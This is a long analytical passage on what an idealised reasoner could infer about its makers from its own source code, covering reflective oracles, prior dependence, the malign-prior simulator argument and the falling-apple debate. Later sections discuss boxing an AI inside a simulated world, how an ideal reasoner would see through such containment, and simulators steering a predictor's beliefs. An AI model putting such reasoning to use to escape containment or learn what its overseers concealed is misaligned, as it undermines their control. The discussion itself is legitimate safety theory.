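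A machine can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. In Matching Pennies, two players using such an oracle each choose heads half the time.

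*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) used this idea to define agents that can reason about worlds containing equally powerful agents. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, partly because *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) provides a reflective oracle that is limit computable. A program can therefore approximate the reflective version of AIXI by improving its answers over time, although the ideal version still has unlimited computation.

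The predictor that Kusum describes belongs to its own class of hypotheses and can learn from models that predict only part of the data. Suppose that every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail to learn even this rule, but Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns it. Source code is similar, since programmers' habits make some parts of a file predictable but not others. However, Kusum's result concerns long-run behaviour, and a single file may be too short for it to help.

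With a reflective oracle, an agent could have a complete source file and find itself in the world. A program can obtain its own text by quining, a standard technique, and some of the agent's hypotheses would describe worlds in which somebody types that text and a machine runs it. The agent could then conclude that it was made by the people who typed the file. But the physics of those worlds would have to give machines access to the oracle, and nobody has found a device in our world that provides it.

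The file would also not fully determine the agent's behaviour. Suppose two agents meet on a road and need to drive on the same side. Fallenstein and colleagues show that each stable solution to such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the same two agents, with the same code, would both drive on the left under one oracle and on the right under another. This doesn't affect the likelihood ratio for legs, since two-legged and four-legged makers would be just as likely as before to write the file.

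### Agents made of parts of the world

In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical form of embedding. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the universe, so the world can copy, change or erase the agent's code like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Soares objects that anyone who uses the model must already have a probability distribution over environments. Such an agent could treat its code as part of the world, but that distribution would largely determine what it concluded about who had put the code there.

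Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses cover the physical world and the results of computations, and it uses sets of probability distributions where an agent has no good reason to pick just one. It assumes no boundary between the agent and the world, so "this world runs my program" can be true in some worlds and false in others. An agent could use its code to look for the worlds that run it, but would still need a way to weigh those worlds to learn about its makers. Wyeth finds the broader infra-Bayesian programme increasingly promising because it tries to design algorithms with provable guarantees, but he suspects that it may not show much about a superintelligence built differently.

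More recent work treats an agent's knowledge of itself as evidence about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Two AIs may behave alike because they come from the same base model, so each can learn about the other from its own behaviour. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff-style prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information, because worlds with similar agents have shorter descriptions.

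Suppose an agent's program takes a million bits to describe. Adding an unrelated program of the same size to the description of its world takes another million bits, while adding a slightly modified copy might take only 10,000. So if the world contains a second agent of about that size, the prior strongly favours a similar one. But a world with no second agent has a description that is shorter still, by 10,000 bits. The effect therefore bears mainly on what other AI projects are like. Evidence that they exist still has to come from elsewhere, such as the benchmarks in the file.

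An agent that predicts itself may also have trouble with its own source code. Wyeth suggests that reading its code would presumably make a reflective agent of this kind certain of its future decisions. To choose well, it would still have to estimate the results of actions it was sure it wouldn't take. If it gave pressing the left button a probability of one in a billion, its estimate of the result might depend mostly on strange hypotheses in which a hardware fault presses the button. The calculation doesn't break down completely, because the probability never reaches exactly zero, but how the agent would behave is an open question.

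These idealised agents rely on more computing power than any physical machine has. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a finite agent inside a world that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent occupies a finite number of cells, so the world always has more capacity than the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise lists as an obstacle that an agent's models have to fit inside the environment they describe. An agent that is a small part of its makers' world therefore can't run every candidate world in full, which the argument requires it to do.

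### Recognising one's own code

Even if an agent has source code, it has to know which file contains that code. A file name such as self.py is only more data, and an engineer could give any file that name.

The agent could test a file by running it on the agent's past inputs and comparing the outputs with the agent's past actions. If the agent has made 100 choices between two buttons, a program that chose at random would match all of them with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>. A perfect match would be strong evidence that the file behaves as the agent does.

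But programs can behave identically and look very different. The test wouldn't detect whether somebody had deleted the comments, renamed the variables or translated the program into another language, although comments and names are some of the best places to look for traces of the makers. The agent might therefore find a program that behaves like its own but had different makers. For some questions this would hardly matter. If both makers belong to the same species, for example, evidence about one maker's legs is also evidence about the other's.

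### Whether code has to mean anything

Another objection is that programs contain no statements about the outside world. Renaming a variable from GRAVITY to x7 throughout a program doesn't change what the program does. A line that multiplies two numbers could calculate force from mass and acceleration, or electrical power from current and voltage. If nothing in the file refers to the agent's makers, it may seem that the agent can't learn anything about them from it.

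The usual reply is that something can be evidence of its cause just by correlating with it. A narrow tree ring, for example, can be evidence of a dry year even though it doesn't mean anything. Similarly, a programmer whose planet has Earth's gravity, and who measures in metres and seconds, is more likely than most to write 9.81 in a routine for falling objects, so finding that number in the code is equally strong evidence of such a programmer whether or not it refers to anything.

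*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines inference in terms of this kind of correlation. The definition starts with all possible histories of a universe. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, there is a question to which the device answers yes in exactly the histories where the quantity has that value. This definition implies limits that apply even to devices more powerful than any computer. For instance, no device can correctly answer whether its answer to that very question will be no.

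Wolpert also distinguishes correlation from knowledge. The temperature of a rock on the moon depends on whether the rock is in sunlight, and under some formal theories the rock would therefore count as knowing whether it is. Under Wolpert's theory it doesn't, because it can't answer questions. Similarly, a source file may correlate with how many legs its makers have, but an agent is needed to turn that correlation into an answer.

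The objection about meaning is stronger when applied to the agent's hypotheses. To calculate the probability that the makers have two legs, the agent needs a rule for finding the makers in each simulated world and counting their legs. Solomonoff's method, which only has to predict, doesn't supply one. The rule might be fairly easy to write for worlds with familiar animals, but it isn't clear what would count as a leg in a world whose physics doesn't allow solid bodies.

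## How the answer depends on the choice of prior

Every description length in the argument depends on the reference machine, including the 5,000 bits of the invented world program and the length of any rule for finding the makers in a simulated world and counting their legs. Two agents with the Solomonoff prior could read the same file, make no mistakes, and still disagree about who wrote it if they used different reference machines.

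The invariance theorem limits how much the lengths can differ. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) − *K<sub>V</sub>*(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where *K<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) is the description length of *x* on *U*. Since each machine can interpret the other's programs, *c* never has to exceed the length of the longer interpreter. "Constant" means only that *c* is the same for every string. It can be very large.

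If a change of machine shortens one hypothesis by *c* bits without changing the length of its rival, the odds between them change by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>, so 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million. Similarly, universal priors as a whole are equivalent up to multiplicative constants (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*). If the interpreters between machines are 2,000 bits long, that constant could be as small as 2<sup>−2,000</sup>.

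For prediction, a fixed difference in description length matters less as the data grow. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that on any sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit by a constant, and a few thousand extra mistakes hardly matter in a billion predictions.

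A source file may end long before that happens. The short file in the earlier example contained 2,000 bits of evidence for the world model, which a 2,000-bit change in the length of the world program could double or cancel. The long file contained 100,000 bits, so the same change would leave at least 98,000.

But even a very long file helps only with questions that its contents bear on. In the calculation about legs, the round numbers had a likelihood ratio of 1.16, or about 0.2 bits. A machine on which two-legged worlds take one more bit to specify than the others would more than cancel that, lowering the agent's final probability of two legs from 22.5% to about 13%. The evidence for other AI projects was stronger, with a combined ratio of 72, or about six bits, but a ten-bit bias against worlds with several projects would still reduce the final probability from 95% to less than 2%.

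### A machine made for bipeds

Suppose that on an ordinary machine *U*, the programs for a world of bipeds and a world of centaurs are each 5,000 bits long. Both worlds contain the source file, and the locators are equally long, so the agent considers the two worlds equally likely.

A second machine stores the biped world's program. If the first bit of its input is 1, it runs the stored program and uses the rest of the input as the locator. If the first bit is 0, it passes the rest of the input to *U*. This machine is universal because it can run anything *U* can with one extra bit of input. A third machine does the same with the centaur world's program.

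| Reference machine | Length of the biped world | Length of the centaur world | Odds for two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 1 to 1 |
| Biped machine | 1 bit | 5,001 bits | 2<sup>5,000</sup> to 1 |
| Centaur machine | 5,001 bits | 1 bit | 1 to 2<sup>5,000</sup> |

The file and the reasoning are the same in every row, but the agent's conclusion ranges from complete indecision to near-certainty in either direction. No realistic source file contains 5,000 bits of evidence about legs, so reading the file couldn't correct either of the biased machines.

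The choice of prior can also prevent the agent from inferring that it had makers. If the prior's reference machine has the agent's source file built in, one bit is enough to print the file. No world model can shorten a one-bit description, so the file, despite its length, would no longer be evidence that anyone exists.

Leike and Hutter prove a lemma that makes such priors easy to construct. If any universal prior they allow is scaled down by a positive fraction, and some or all of the freed weight goes to a single hypothesis in the class, the result is another universal prior. In one of their examples, a single environment gets 99.9% of the weight. So requiring a prior to be universal does little more than rule out giving any of these hypotheses zero weight.

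### What badly chosen machines do to AIXI

Leike and Hutter use priors like these to show that AIXI, unlike a predictor, has no invariance theorem, so a bad choice of universal Turing machine can permanently ruin its behaviour.

The first construction applies to an AIXI that maximizes reward over a fixed number of steps. The machine reads a string of random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. If the agent can press one of two buttons, every hypothesis in which the right button gives reward is matched by an equally probable one in which the left button does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them.

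The second is the dogmatic prior. Suppose the dogma is "always press left" and rewards range from 0 to 1. The prior gives a weight of 0.5 to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as AIXI presses left, but gives no reward ever again once AIXI presses right. It gives a weight of 0.005 to the ordinary mixture itself. The two make identical predictions as long as AIXI presses left, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the first. Pressing right therefore has an expected reward below 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum. AIXI will keep pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

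The same method works for any computable policy. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior would stick to that policy, although it could earn an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin.

These results also affect the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI, but it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest if the test uses a different one. On some machines, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of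 machine.

An agent that only reads a file doesn't have to choose between buttons, so the invariance theorem still limits how much the choice of prior affects its predictions. But its beliefs about legs can still depend on the prior, because the odds between two hypotheses never change if both make the same predictions about everything the agent observes. The dogmatic prior works for the same reason.

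More varied experience would help. Leike and Hutter suggest giving AIXI an extra tendency to explore. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. An agent with a camera could learn about legs by looking. But a dogmatic prior could stop AIXI from ever turning the camera on, and the agent in the thought experiment has only its file.

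### Are some machines more natural than others?

One could dismiss the biped machine on the grounds that nobody would choose it, and justify this by requiring the reference machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine. On *U*, an interpreter for the biped machine takes more than 5,000 bits because it has to include the whole biped world, so the rule excludes it.

Leike and Hutter object that this still requires choosing a standard machine. If the biped machine is the standard, it has the shortest possible interpreter, and the centaur machine is the unnatural one. In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by letting every machine simulate every other, with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter. This process has no stable distribution, so it can't be used to determine which machines are natural.

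Machines that nobody designed to be biased can also differ a lot. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes as possible lengths for a program that runs Conway's Game of Life. The shortest and longest differ by 720 bits, which changes the weight of even this tiny world by a factor of 2<sup>720</sup>.

This matters less than it seems, because the odds for two legs depend on how the machine treats bipeds compared with centaurs. A language that needs 720 more bits for physics probably needs about 720 more for both worlds, so most of the difference cancels. I expect ordinary programming languages to disagree about legs by a few bits at most, although nobody has measured this. But the source file supplies less than a few bits of evidence about legs. The choice of language matters much less for the claim that somebody wrote the file, if the file is long enough to contain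 tens of thousands of bits of evidence for it.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the standard replies to two criticisms conflict. To the criticism that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. To the criticism that the prior is uncomputable, they reply that it has computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge with one another, so an agent that has to use an approximation can't rely on the first reply. An agent that can use the exact prior avoids this dilemma, but it still needs enough relevant data for convergence to help, and its source code alone may not provide enough.

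The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity justifies Solomonoff prediction. He argues that its real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that a computable procedure can capture the pattern in the data. On this view, choosing a machine means choosing how much weight to give each such pattern, and calling the favoured ones "simple" gives no further reason to think they are true. If he is right, the agent can't defend its opinion about legs by saying that two-legged worlds are simpler. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly asks whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective.

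### Worlds that simulate other worlds

Even on a machine that everyone accepts as natural, the shortest program that produces the file might not describe the world in which the programmers typed it. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that much of the Solomonoff prior's weight could be under the control of civilisations in other simple worlds. Mark Xu's version of the argument goes roughly like this:

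1. Some very short programs generate worlds in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that their laws of physics are short, and realise that their world therefore has a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior.
3. They want to influence other worlds, so they run simulations to find out where somebody uses the prior to make important decisions.
4. In a place that a short locator can find, they write out the data that one of these decision-makers has already seen.
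5. The program that simulates their world and reads from that place now fits the data. If it is short enough, it dominates the decision-maker's predictions, and the inhabitants can choose what it predicts next.

Xu estimates that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and instructions for reading one cell. Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the most speculative part, because nobody knows whether one that fits into an 8-by-8 square would ever produce a civilisation.

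The simulators still have to print exactly the right data, which is difficult if the data are a source file full of other people's decisions. A program that uses their world must specify the accidents that shaped the file, just as a program that models our universe directly must. The simulators' advantage is in the rest of the locator. The direct program must pick the code out of a universe that is mostly stars, dust and rocks. The simulators are interested only in minds that make decisions, so their output may already be limited to the sort of data that such minds receive.

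Wei Dai, the author of several of the early discussions of Solomonoff's method on LessWrong, offered a simple comparison, which Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes. Suppose that the real world and the simulators' world have the same physics but different starting conditions, and that the simulators run a trillion copies of the real world. Here is a version with invented numbers, leaving out the accidents that both descriptions must specify:

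| | Real world | One simulation | A trillion simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Finding the file | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | 980 bits |
| Total | 6,100 bits | 6,120 bits | 6,080 bits |

If the real world takes 1,000 bits to find and each of a trillion simulated copies takes 1,020, the simulations together outweigh the real world by a factor of about a million. This is because a trillion copies have about 2^40 times the weight of one, which more than offsets the extra 20 bits needed to find each copy. If each copy took 1,060 bits to find, the real world would outweigh the simulations by the same factor.

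Vanessa Kosoy's review of Xu's post describes a situation much closer to ours than the usual argument, which is about an agent that makes predictions over a long period. You wake up with no memories but with powerful reasoning skills, and seven wizards tell you that they have summoned you to save their world. You wonder why they summoned you rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. To answer this, you study which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to do, which Kosoy calls metacosmology. You discover that many civilisations would simulate somebody in exactly your position. Their existence would explain why you are who you are, so you conclude that they probably made you.

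Kosoy thinks this problem doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff's method. It requires an agent that favours simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations rather than about the world as a whole, and can reason well enough to do metacosmology. AIXI meets all three conditions.

### What the simulators would do to beliefs about the makers

If the agent accepts the argument, "makers" could mean either the people who typed the source file or the beings who run the simulation.

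Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 90% to being in a simulation. In the earlier calculation, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to its programmers having two legs. If the simulators copy real civilisations without favouring any kind of body, simulated programmers have two legs as often as real ones do, and the answer is still 22.5%. If the question is about the simulators, and they are legless patterns of cells, the probability falls to 2.25%. It also falls to 2.25% if the simulators invented the file and no programmer typed it.

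The simulators might also prefer to copy certain kinds of civilisation, perhaps those most likely to build powerful AI. The agent's beliefs about its programmers' legs would then depend on the simulators' interests. It would have to infer those interests from the prior, because a faithful copy of the source file wouldn't describe them.

The effect on the claim that other AI projects exist depends on which world the claim is about. The claim is almost certainly true of the simulators' world, because a civilisation that simulates many AI systems has other AI systems. But the simulators could save effort by simulating only the agent and what it observes. The benchmarks and licences in the file would then be fabricated, and the rival companies they suggest would never have existed. If the agent gives this kind of simulation a probability of 60% and everything else 40%, the probability of rivals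 in the programmers' own world falls from the earlier 95% to 38%.

### Objections to the simulator argument

Xu argues that a program can predict honestly for a long time and then cheat without anyone writing the cheating into it, because the cheating follows from the inhabitants' plans, which follow from the laws of their world. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that is always honest. Another difficulty is that the inhabitants may not control the easiest places to read from their world, such as its first few cells. Christiano answers that an honest program also has to read from an awkward place, such as one camera on one planet, so the comparison depends on which place is easier to specify.

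In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen argues that the inhabitants can't learn which part of their world the program prints, however long they study their physics. Suppose a machine has 80 instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. There are 3<sup>80</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes about 127 bits, however clever the inhabitants are. Christiano replies that they can ignore arrangements they have no way to control, and can write their message in many places at once, using giant clumps of matter or extremely energetic particles. He expects some of these to be much easier for a program to find than an ordinary camera. This seems plausible, but neither Cohen nor Christiano has a calculation that settles it.

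The simulators must also understand the agent they want to influence. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the sceptical side argues that this requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A participant replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. The gap has to be especially large for the idealised agent, because the simulators live in a computable world and can't run the agent. They have to predict its behaviour by reasoning about it.

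Changing the prior might weaken the simulators' influence. Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises a world that has to run for billions of years before anyone in it can write a message. Xu thinks this might help, but mentions a reply by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can still contain slower ones whose goals cause trouble. Xu also suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using very precise historical data that would take the simulators a lot of computation to reproduce, so that they would not know which machine to aim at. This makes use of the fact that the choice of machine is arbitrary, but it would also make the agent's opinion about legs partly random.

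In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that Solomonoff's method is mostly a distraction, because any system that believes in large numbers of simulations could go wrong in the same way. In Matolcsi's example, humanity asks an AI whether a war with some aliens would turn out well. The AI decides it is probably in a simulation run by beings who sympathise with the aliens. It expects these beings to arrange a bad outcome, so it predicts one.

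Matolcsi's solution is to weight each possibility by how much depends on it. A decision in the real world may affect whole galaxies, while one in a simulation that takes little computation affects very little, so it makes sense to act as if the world were real even if it probably isn't. This is sensible advice about how to act, but it doesn't settle what the agent would believe about a question such as whether its makers have two legs. Its beliefs would still take all the simulations into account.

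Wyeth used to reject the simulator argument because he thought the universal prior was the correct way to reason, so if it gave simulators substantial weight, we should too. He changed his mind in part because the prior doesn't include the assumption that it is being run on a computer. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is a thinking thing inside it, but a hypothesis that describes our universe without simulators needs extra bits to specify this. The simulators' hypothesis needs far fewer extra bits. Wyeth compares the result to the argument "I think, therefore God exists", in which someone is so surprised to be a mind and not a rock that they infer a creator who cares about minds.

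He still doubts that the argument works in practice. The simulators' world must be simple and produce life fairly early, because late dates can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have huge amounts of computing power and care about worlds they will never see. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. An agent that never observes an intervention should gradually stop expecting one, but the agent with a single source file can't do this because it has no later observations.

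I think the argument shows that the file does little to constrain the agent's larger picture of the world, but not that simulators would dominate that picture. That remains unclear because every length in the comparison is a guess, and a shift of a few dozen bits is enough to decide the question either way.

### Starting from the observer instead of the world

Both the biped machine and the simulators raise the question of which world produced the file. *Law without Law* (Müller, 2020) proposes a theory that begins with an observer's state, represented as a string of bits, rather than with a world. Its single postulate is that algorithmic probability, the same kind of weighting as in the Solomonoff prior, determines the chances of what the observer will experience next. Those chances depend only on the observer's state, and the theory has no underlying physical world that would determine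 the answer.

Müller proves that even on this seemingly solipsistic view, an observer's experiences will, in the long run, very probably look as if they came from an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. As in Solomonoff prediction, experiences that continue a simple regularity in the observer's past are highly probable.

Solomonoff's weights express how strongly an agent should expect something, and the world may turn out differently, whereas Müller treats the weights as the actual chances. So if simulators really did control a large part of the total weight, then on Müller's theory the agent would have a real chance of experiencing what they had written, rather than merely being deceived by them.

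An agent that has read only its source code could still ask about its makers' legs, but the question would become how likely it would be to see two legs if it later met them. Before then, the theory doesn't supply an independent fact about their bodies for the agent to discover.

Müller's theory also depends on the reference machine. His results about an external world concern what happens as an observer accumulates experience, when the choice of machine matters less. An agent with one file has only begun to accumulate it, and if the reference machine had the biped world built in, the agent would be much more likely to meet makers with two legs.

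## What the idealisation shows about real systems

The best-known claim about how much a mind could infer from very little data comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though "as a hypothesis" and perhaps not as the leading one.

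In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars change brightness, one each second, in a sequence timed to reach their planet. They treat bright and dim as binary digits, collect 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half, and arrange them in a grid. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. From the first grid, physicists theorise that it shows a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. To test such theories fairly, they show students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and see how well the students predict the rest. The second grid supports the theory, and people go on to work out much of the physics of the senders' world and guess how the senders evolved. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence.

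For AIXI, the claim about the apple is true but trivial. Before it sees anything, AIXI gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including programs that calculate the predictions of general relativity, so it doesn't need the webcam to consider general relativity. The claim is more interesting for an agent that can consider only some of the possible theories, because that agent needs a reason to think of this one.

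Yudkowsky also stated limits that apply to any reasoner. An agent can't expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A message that repeats itself carries no more information than its compressed version. And an agent can't learn anything about a quantity from a bit that has no correlation with it across all the worlds the agent considers probable.

The limit on correlation matters most for the apple. Three webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits before compression. Yudkowsky estimates the laws of physics at 500 bits. The frames therefore contain more than enough data to pick out a theory of that length, if enough of their bits depend on which theory is true.

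The message in the story easily meets this condition because it consists of pictures of the senders' world. Later frames show the senders using tentacles to move objects and make signs. The message is therefore much more like a source file containing a drawing of the programmers' office than like an ordinary program.

### What three frames leave undecided

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a rebuttal, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It takes the claim to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a fairly high probability, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations without deducing anything. Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity was weaker than this.

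titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns as it falls, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. Three frames are enough to show that the apple is speeding up. But after 2,000 frames of a steady fall, another one adds almost nothing.

According to Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly moving together. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times that force. In ten seconds without any breeze, the attraction would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation uses the force as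 if it were the acceleration, but even the corrected distance is too small for the webcam to detect. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a very sensitive balance that he shielded from draughts.

The frames also can't show how gravity changes with distance. If somebody drops the apple at the first frame of an ordinary video, it falls about two centimetres by the third. Under Newton's law, the pull gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the centre of the Earth, but this changes the apple's position by less than the width of an atom compared with a constant pull. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same fall with no gravity. To explain the fall, a theory in which masses attract each other has to add an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture.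 The evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton was subtler still, and included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

In the discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind already fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces. Such a mind could take it seriously without any measurement in its favour. titotal replied that Einstein had other physics to guide him, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. An agent with only three frames would lack that guidance, and its simplest theory would be a constant downward acceleration. They disagree partly about the prior, and the frames can't resolve that disagreement.

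Another reader pointed out that the laws of physics would be a small part of AIXI's description, which would also have to specify a planet, an apple, a camera, and how the scene becomes a grid of pixels. AIXI might even prefer a world with more complicated laws if they made the picture easier to locate. Locating the source file within a world raises the same difficulty.

titotal's most entertaining objection is that the rebuttal's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so nobody could correctly deduce from the pictures that either theory governs what they show. An ideal agent could still ask what sort of world contains people who make pictures of apples, and try to learn that world's physics. It would then be using the pictures as things that somebody made, much as the agent in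 the thought experiment uses its source file, and the way the apple falls would hardly matter.

### Why learning takes many steps

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* appeared two weeks later and agrees with titotal's rebuttal, but argues that the whole question is confused because it assumes a system that is superintelligent yet knows nothing about the world. It argues that such a system is mathematically impossible, since intelligence consists largely of stored, reusable knowledge.

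Stored knowledge can save computation, as it does when children learn to multiply. They begin by adding repeatedly, then memorise the table for single digits, and then use the table to multiply longer numbers. Working out 4,729 × 8,356 by repeated addition takes thousands of additions. With the table, it takes 16 small products and some adding up. Stored knowledge can also help with unfamiliar tasks. Researchers found that GPT-2, an early language model trained on text, could identify images reasonably well with few changes.

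A defender of the apple claim could reply that the superintelligence might start with the right concepts built in, but the author answers that these are also knowledge and have to come from somewhere. Engineers call such built-in assumptions inductive bias. For example, they designed some image-recognition networks so that moving an object across the picture does not change what the networks recognise. A new network's random starting weights could in principle match those of a fully trained one, but with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 2<sup>−16,000,000,000</sup>. In practice, the knowledge has to come from a designer, from evolution or from earlier learning.

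This is a good argument that learning takes some minimum number of steps, but the author doesn't know the number and admits that it might be quite small for gravity. Human learning is a poor guide to that minimum. One reader observed that a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, could beat all of humanity at multiplication, and asked why learning should be different. Another noted that human DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, which seems to limit how much knowledge evolution could have built in. The author replied that turning DNA into a person also requires the machinery of a living cell, parts of which the DNA does not describe.

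One reader proposed that a superintelligence could keep millions of hypotheses in memory and act on all of them, weighted by probability, without settling on a theory of gravity. This is close to what Yudkowsky's "as a hypothesis" suggests. The author replied that the system would still have to construct every hypothesis, which takes time, and could skip steps only by reusing something it had already learned.

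Showing that a problem is computationally hard also may not show that an AI can't get around it in practice. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases of a problem. A system that accepts a slightly imperfect answer can often find one with far less computation. For example, researchers found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A system can also avoid the hard problem by solving a different one. The documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had many ways to read encrypted data without breaking the encryption, such as stealing keys or tampering with computers in the post. Similarly, an AI that can't work out its makers' anatomy from its code could look for a photograph of them.

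### A simulated world as the only evidence

In 2010, Jacob Cannell suggested on LessWrong that people could prevent an AI from finding such photographs by developing it inside a simulated world whose inhabitants would not know of anything outside it. Cannell claimed that if the simulation were as realistic and consistent as our own universe, the inhabitants would have too little information to speculate usefully about ours. Information could enter the simulation while people were building it, but afterwards information could only flow out.

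Cannell supported this by comparing the inhabitants with us. Cannell thought that we are probably in a simulation too, but that our universe contains too little information for us to discover much about whatever is outside it. This is weak evidence, because people may have found no traces of an outside world either because there are none or because people aren't clever enough to recognise them.

A critic in the discussion argued that simulating a civilisation from its beginning would require too much computation, and that the inhabitants could detect any shortcuts. Cannell replied that the inhabitants would be easier to fool than we are, because their senses would have developed inside the simulation. This may be true of inhabitants with ordinary abilities, but an ideal reasoner would notice any shortcut that left a trace in the same data.

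A more basic problem is that the builders can put a lot of information into the world before they close it. Cannell was willing to start the simulation only a few generations in the past and to fill it with simulated people. The inhabitants would then know all about two-legged programmers, but they wouldn't know that their makers looked like them. An ideal agent would consider who is likely to build a world like this. If two-legged makers were five times as likely as others to simulate two-legged people, prior odds of 1 to 4 that the makers had two legs would become 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. That is much stronger evidence than round numbers in a source file, and making the simulated physics perfectly consistent would not remove it.

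The proposal also fails to keep information out if, as the LessWrong participant assumed in February of the same year, the AI can read its own code, because that code is part of what the builders bring in from outside. Cannell's claim is more plausible for a simulation with simple rules and no people, whose inhabitants never see the program that runs them.

### For and against an ideal nobody can build

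All of these arguments use an ideal reasoner to draw conclusions about ordinary ones. *Unbounded analysis*, an article from Arbital, defends this method for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve in practice. If people can't describe a program that would solve a problem even on an impossibly large computer, they are still confused about what the problem requires.

Poe's essay on the chess automaton is the main example. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a republished version of Blaine's dialogue, explains why Poe thought a machine couldn't play chess. In algebra, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, both players can choose among many moves, so Poe concluded that a mind must be doing the choosing. He correctly identified what makes chess difficult, but he missed that a machine could go through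 the alternatives one after another.

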